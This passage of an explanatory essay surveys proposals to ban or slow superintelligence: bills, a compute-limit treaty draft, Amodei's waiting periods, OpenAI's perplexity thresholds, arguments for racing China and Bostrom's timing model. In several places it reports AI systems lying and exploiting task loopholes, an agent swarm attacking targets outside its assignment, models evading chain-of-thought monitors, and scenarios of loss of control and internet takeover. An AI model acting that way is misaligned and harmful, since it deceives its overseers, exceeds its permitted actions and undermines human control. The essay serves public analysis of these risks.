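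Legislators have since gone further. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and commit the government to seeking an international ban, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Later that month, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill in the United States that would ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban, and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump told the United Nations the week the bill was unveiled, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Sanders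 intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A regulator could check whether a system meets this part of the definition only by testing it after it is built, which would be too late if MIRI's argument is right.

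### What a prohibition would contain

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Their draft agreement instead limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs advance approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
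| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation some companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models.

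The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen to fit the training limits. At half their top speed, which is realistic, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore complete a medium-sized training run but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

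Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at medium-sized training runs, and inspectors from either country could refuse permission. A technical body would run the system day to day under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside the system or broke its rules, and could then disrupt those countries' work by other means. Whether inspectors could catch a determined cheat is uncertain, partly because secure monitoring devices built into chips do not exist yet.

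The draft also forbids some research, including work on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think compute limits would otherwise fail, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year after the limit took effect, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

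The halt has no set end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree on which methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Because both council members must consent to a lasting change in the training limits, either could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied.

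### Lost benefits, uncertain odds and intrusive powers

A long halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of the American lead in AI and losses to industry and investors. People who might have been cured would die waiting, which is the basis of Bostrom's argument against long delay.

Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, replies that the choice is between building superintelligence recklessly now and building it properly later. He once wanted to create AI as quickly as possible, and he and Soares would think it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds. But he argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the sick along with everyone else. He adds that ordinary medical research and specialised AI can continue, and suggests that dying people have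 their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody has been revived this way, so the last suggestion offers little to someone who is dying now. The rest of the reply is convincing if disaster is nearly certain. If the risk is 10%, the sick would probably survive a rush to superintelligence, and some would be cured.

Most experts whose estimates MIRI cites are much less certain of disaster than MIRI is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The majority gave a lower chance. Bengio has put the chance at 20%, and Amodei has given 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

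MIRI's confidence in extinction requires each step of its argument to be almost certain. The argument from human-level machines to extinction has four steps: machines surpass human ability, they pursue goals persistently, training gives them goals fatal to people, and nobody gets a second attempt. For all four to hold with a probability of 90%, each must have a probability of about 97%, given the steps before it. If each has a probability of 80%, the combined probability is 41%, and if each has 60%, it is 13%. These figures don't estimate the total risk, because there may be other routes to disaster, but they show that modest doubts about each step bring the probability well below 90%, and that it takes much more doubt to bring it below 10%.

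The first two steps are well supported, at least as claims about what developers are trying to build. The third is strong if it claims only that training does not reliably set behaviour. Users can still trick models into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie. The claim that the resulting goals would almost always be fatal needs further argument. MIRI's researchers compare possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, but developers do not draw goals at random, and they acknowledge in their essay that training is much less random than evolution. On the last step, nobody can safely rehearse the moment when a system first has a real chance to take over, but it is unclear how much researchers could learn beforehand from weaker systems.

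Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since nuclear regulators already guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their case therefore does not depend on a probability as high as 90%. This is a good reason not to race, but it does not by itself favour a ban over slower development. Miotti claims that slowing down would do nothing about the danger, while Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

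The draft would let governments interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in their organisations and punish them for teaching or publishing forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if somebody did align a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. Supporters of slower, regulated development can make the same argument against an unregulated race.

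Precedent supports some of these powers better than others. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and inspecting data centres would be similar. Under a 1946 American law, some nuclear information is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

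Leaving research unrestricted would make enforcement more intrusive before long. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

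## The case for building it at a controlled pace

Amodei opposes a ban on superintelligence, but he also thinks developers are now moving too fast. He gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits for medicine, science and the poor would be very large, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think people could not build it safely. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that when he called for a slowdown in September 2026, his rivals Altman and Musk agreed, with Musk writing "Dario is right".

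Amodei thinks developers can lower the chance of an AI disaster by training a system carefully, understanding what it is doing, and holding it back when something looks wrong. Suppose a system built in a hurry has a 10% chance of escaping control, and the same system built two years later, after more testing, has a 2% chance. Waiting might then be better than either rushing or giving the system up. MIRI's researchers would dispute the 2%, because they expect alignment to take far longer than two years.

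The worry about authoritarian states is an argument only against a halt that excludes them, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would also bind China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. In that case, the argument for continuing would have to rest only on the benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely.

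### The race to the top

Amodei's race to the top relies on setting an example, not on hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Competitors can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to oversee the industry better. His main example is recruitment. He writes that once a few candidates have told a company they turned it down because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, the company almost always becomes much more interested in that practice. This is his own recollection, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

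The September essay provided a more public example. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

A practice is likely to spread this way if the staff and goodwill that competitors gain by adopting it outweigh what they give up. Admitting evaluators may be worthwhile for them, but giving up months of progress may not, since a company that falls behind can also lose recruits. Amodei doesn't expect example to be enough. He wants binding rules, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public.

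The method works best for the company in front, but that company's lead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. He adds in a footnote that the method also works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic could improve the industry from second place, it has less need to lead. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and inducing its competitors to do the same. If the best available safety practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the improvement in safety does not justify the race to superintelligence.

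### From a letter to a draft law

Until early 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted compulsory outside tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that failed. He reserved tougher measures for a time when AI looked more like nuclear material than an aeroplane.

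In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there is no way to slow everyone down together. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

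In their personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Sutskever warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. Someone could sign hoping never to have to use the tools.

By September Amodei wanted to use them, and he gave two reasons. AI was speeding up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

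Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of this research before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Ord's worry about nearsightedness matters less now than it did.

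His plan had three steps. First, embedded evaluators would check that each company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he urged companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

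The second essay, from 30 November, outlines a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, examine the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
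3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a developer for making its models safer. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model before it existed. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so it is unknown how strict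 the licence would be.

### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train their own successors, each better at the task than the last. In full recursive self-improvement, no human takes part. Amodei thinks today's systems cannot do this but may be able to soon. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published version for commercial reasons.

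Without a required waiting period, a new model can start work on its successor the day it is finished. If each model is a better researcher than the last, each successor takes less time to build. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait also gives people time to study each model before it helps build another.

The table shows how many generations a developer could complete in a year if each new model had to wait before starting work on the next one.

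| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 60-day wait between generations reduces the number a developer can build by about a quarter when each takes half a year to build, but by more than nine-tenths when each takes five days. So the rule has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

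The rule is less restrictive than the table suggests, because it applies only to the new model. The previous one can keep working during those weeks, so a developer might still train new models more often. The wait does limit the length of a chain in which each model helps to build the next, but not how much better each model is than the last. Five large steps in a year could be more dangerous than twenty small ones. A legislature would also have to define "much more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models a little at a time.

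Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would permit up to 26 generations a year. Amodei calls it an experiment and admits that it is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps to it, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as improving capability. The distinction is hard to draw, since a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning might serve both purposes. Amodei's general answer to such doubts is embedded evaluators, who could check a company's claims from inside but might miss the research that matters if they lacked full access.

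### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. OpenAI would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman want the same standards for every developer, so that none falls behind because it was careful.

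They would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to that token. The average error over the text is the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

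Pachocki (2026) had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's scores, even though the scores help competitors see where the company stands. The test data come from internal OpenAI code that the company held out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data. The last column below converts each score into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

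| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The gains look small, but Pachocki argues that small gains have come with large and unexpected new abilities. He does not know which abilities will appear in the next range, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

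Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit accounts for better training methods, because a method that improves prediction also lowers perplexity. Scher and colleagues, who drafted compute limits, think those limits would fail without restrictions on research into training methods. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses of the score that Pachocki admits. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason in writing before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and close to it a tiny improvement might mean a large increase in intelligence.

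The most damaging of these problems is that perplexity does not reflect later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, though they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress. The problem of comparing models from different companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft's score can be compared with OpenAI's because the two models divide text into tokens in the same way. For models that divide it differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the error per byte of text.

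For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would ask whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. Developers now often use another program to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Pachocki suggests that developers might stay below the first threshold until someone invents a successor to these monitors. He did not specify the threshold or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

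Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, so the two companies could probably agree on much of the science. They differ more on who would slow development. Amodei wants a government agency that can stop a training run. Parekh observes that Altman and Brockman's statement includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. A developer that ignored their limits would face no penalty, and the others would have to either fall behind or ignore the limits too.

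### Whether the rules would protect the companies that propose them

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the conservative American site Hot Air, adds that the auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which would give the company power over its competitors.

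Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies. That protects a firm like Argil as long as it stays small, but a newcomer would have to comply with the full rules just as it began to compete with the leaders. To keep officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions, he asks for a defined administrative process, and in June he also proposed protection against political favouritism. Governments could do some of the auditors' testing themselves, since Anthropic already works with the British government's AI security institute and its American counterpart, as well as with METR.

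Other critics suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that its lobbying aims at minimal oversight despite what Amodei writes in his essays. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws. In November Amodei took the opposite position, that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they have followed the rules. An established company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either, so the essay is evidence against the charge of self-interest, though what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when Congress drafts a bill will be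 better evidence.

### Whether the pace would still be too fast

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's programme, including independent audits, continued liability and the freedom of states to go further, but he doubts that it would restrain an unwilling company. Such a company could write risk assessments that met the legal requirements and revealed little, and compulsory tests achieve nothing unless a bad result has consequences. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how the company would find out that it couldn't.

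Some people doubt that the leading companies mean to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". According to Tech Trenches, the same prospectus, filed in October, disclosed that the company had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. That counts in its favour, but the delay is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would take four to six generations to add up to a year.

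Amodei answers that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how far they can slow down alone. He wants to protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, and also to reach an agreement with China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead allows more delay than Amodei admits.

Both companies say they would give up superintelligence if they could not build it safely. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they ask every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They do not specify what finding would lead OpenAI to stop for good, or who would judge that the company had reached that point.

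## The case for getting there first, or fast

Amodei wants to use part of the American lead over China to work on safety. Some people think that lead is too valuable to give up, and others think each year without superintelligence leads to too many deaths. The two arguments often appear together, but they have different premises. The argument about rivals is a reason to hurry only if someone else is trying to build superintelligence. The argument about deaths would apply even to a world government with no rivals, and it does not favour any country.

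### Why a country might want to be first

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build superintelligence first. He predicted that it would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), and he feared that it could also make totalitarian rule permanent. He therefore wanted the United States to compete fiercely and build a "healthy lead". It could use some of that lead for alignment work during the most dangerous period, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

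So the argument is partly about safety, since only a country with a long lead can pause for long and still finish first. People who want a slowdown can share the worry behind the argument, as Amodei does. In a 2024 essay, he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

American officials and advisers have put the point more bluntly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Sacks said "every month counts" in the same period.

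These officials may not mean what Aschenbrenner meant. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can have without being first to superintelligence. The government has not acted as if it were in an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

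### What would make the advantage decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would provide a military advantage of this kind only under two conditions.

For a short lead to be enough to defeat a rival, military ability would have to improve extremely fast. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If the power of its weapons doubles every year, they are about 41% more powerful than its rival's, and the rival can probably still defend itself. If their power doubles every month, they are 64 times as powerful. Slow improvement would also give the rival time to see defeat coming and interfere.

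Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. An advantage over a nuclear power must therefore be nearly perfect, since a missile shield that stops 99% of 300 warheads still lets three through.

Some analysts worry that AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or design an impenetrable shield. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat either, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also find it far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A rival might steal the model, for example, and lose little by coming second.

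Nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues liken people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a reason to take the possibility seriously without basing a national strategy on it.

### Why the premise also makes racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept the premise for the sake of argument, and assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then argue that racing is dangerous because of the same beliefs that make winning valuable.

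One danger is war. If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, Chinese leaders have a reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres and chip factories. They might judge a limited attack less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this risk:

- China's leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no race to win.
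- The project might stay secret. But its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide, and spies got into the original Manhattan Project.
- China's leaders might think they could win the race themselves. But they would believe this only if the race was close.

The last of these complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety work also gives the rival more reason to attack.

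Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not work, and bombing a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would also add to the tension over the island.

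Loss of control is another danger. Katzke and Futerman argue about how the premise changes this risk, but take no position on how likely it is overall. Losing control would be much worse if the system could defeat every army. Such a system would also probably have to improve very quickly to gain that lead, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Competition would also tempt each side to move researchers from safety to capability.

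The winner's own citizens would also be in danger. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could dominate China, which might be one company, one project leader or part of the security services, could also dominate the United States. A coup would become much easier. A democracy might want its superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders, much as it wants its soldiers to. Working out how to do this takes time and public debate, which a hurried, secret project would not allow.

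Even so, a government can have a reason to race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they consider domination as bad as extinction, they will build. But if the American project also has a 15% chance of provoking a catastrophic war, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and holding back is safer. The 15% is invented, and anything below about 11% would still favour building.

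The example also assumes that defeat and extinction are equally bad. But when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

People who expect superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage can avoid much of this criticism, because rivals would have less reason to attack and an escaped system would be less powerful. But coming second would then be bearable, so there would be less reason to take great risks to come first.

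### Whether China is racing

Katzke and Futerman accept that if one country is going to build superintelligence, the other is better off trying too. Each would rather hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what China is doing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China neither talks nor acts as if it wants to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when Washington believes that regulation helps China. If American leaders act on the story, China may feel compelled to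 start racing.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, though it is somewhat stronger here because a large project is hard to hide. Chinese companies are certainly trying to build general AI, and their models are only months behind the American ones. But the Chinese government may want a strong AI industry without having decided to build superintelligence first. Even without such a decision, a Chinese company could still build it before the United States does.

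Rendall and colleagues also question what would happen if the United States won. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to win without provoking a war, and then either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China without unacceptable harm. The plan also requires an American government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

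Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. Fear of a rival's decisive advantage is also a reason to cooperate, because an agreement that stopped everyone from building superintelligence would stop China too. It is uncertain whether governments could enforce one. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away solutions to alignment, which needs no agreement. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Alignment methods are harder to share safely if they also make a system more capable.

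### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and objects to the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery may kill the patient, but without it the patient will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

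His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

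(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is so high because the possible 1,400 years of life are 35 times the 40 years at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching with a 97% chance of extinction, since people could also wait and make the system safer. His next model adds that choice. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year before the launch, and that safety research reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly gain in safety no longer makes up for the yearly deaths. That happens when the risk has fallen to

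(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the formula gives 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or 19%.

The waiting times below come from a table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column applies the formula.

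| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Launch when risk is no higher than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

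The falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. When the risk starts at 99% and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore partly factual, and nobody has measured either the starting risk or how fast it would fall.

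### What Bostrom's result depends on

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, extinction destroys far more than eight billion lives. Suppose the future of humanity is worth 100 times as much as the lives of people alive today. A year's wait that loses 2.5% of present lives is then justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on an impersonal view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

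Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this choice settles the answer in advance, because if only present people matter and only AI can greatly extend their lives, humanity should gamble on AI. They also said that existing people care about more than their own lifespans, and that many want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth working out. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, but this does not show that voters would accept a 19% risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances.

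The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are not yet old. Using it in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the answer would still be years rather than months.

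Other assumptions can move the best launch date by decades. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice under the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. If extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many, the best wait is 4.4 years.

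The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose and less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually favours an earlier launch.

Two further objections concern what the model leaves out. Some commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. Others asked why Bostrom had not given more attention to medicine that extends life without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in such medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

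### Hurrying first and pausing later

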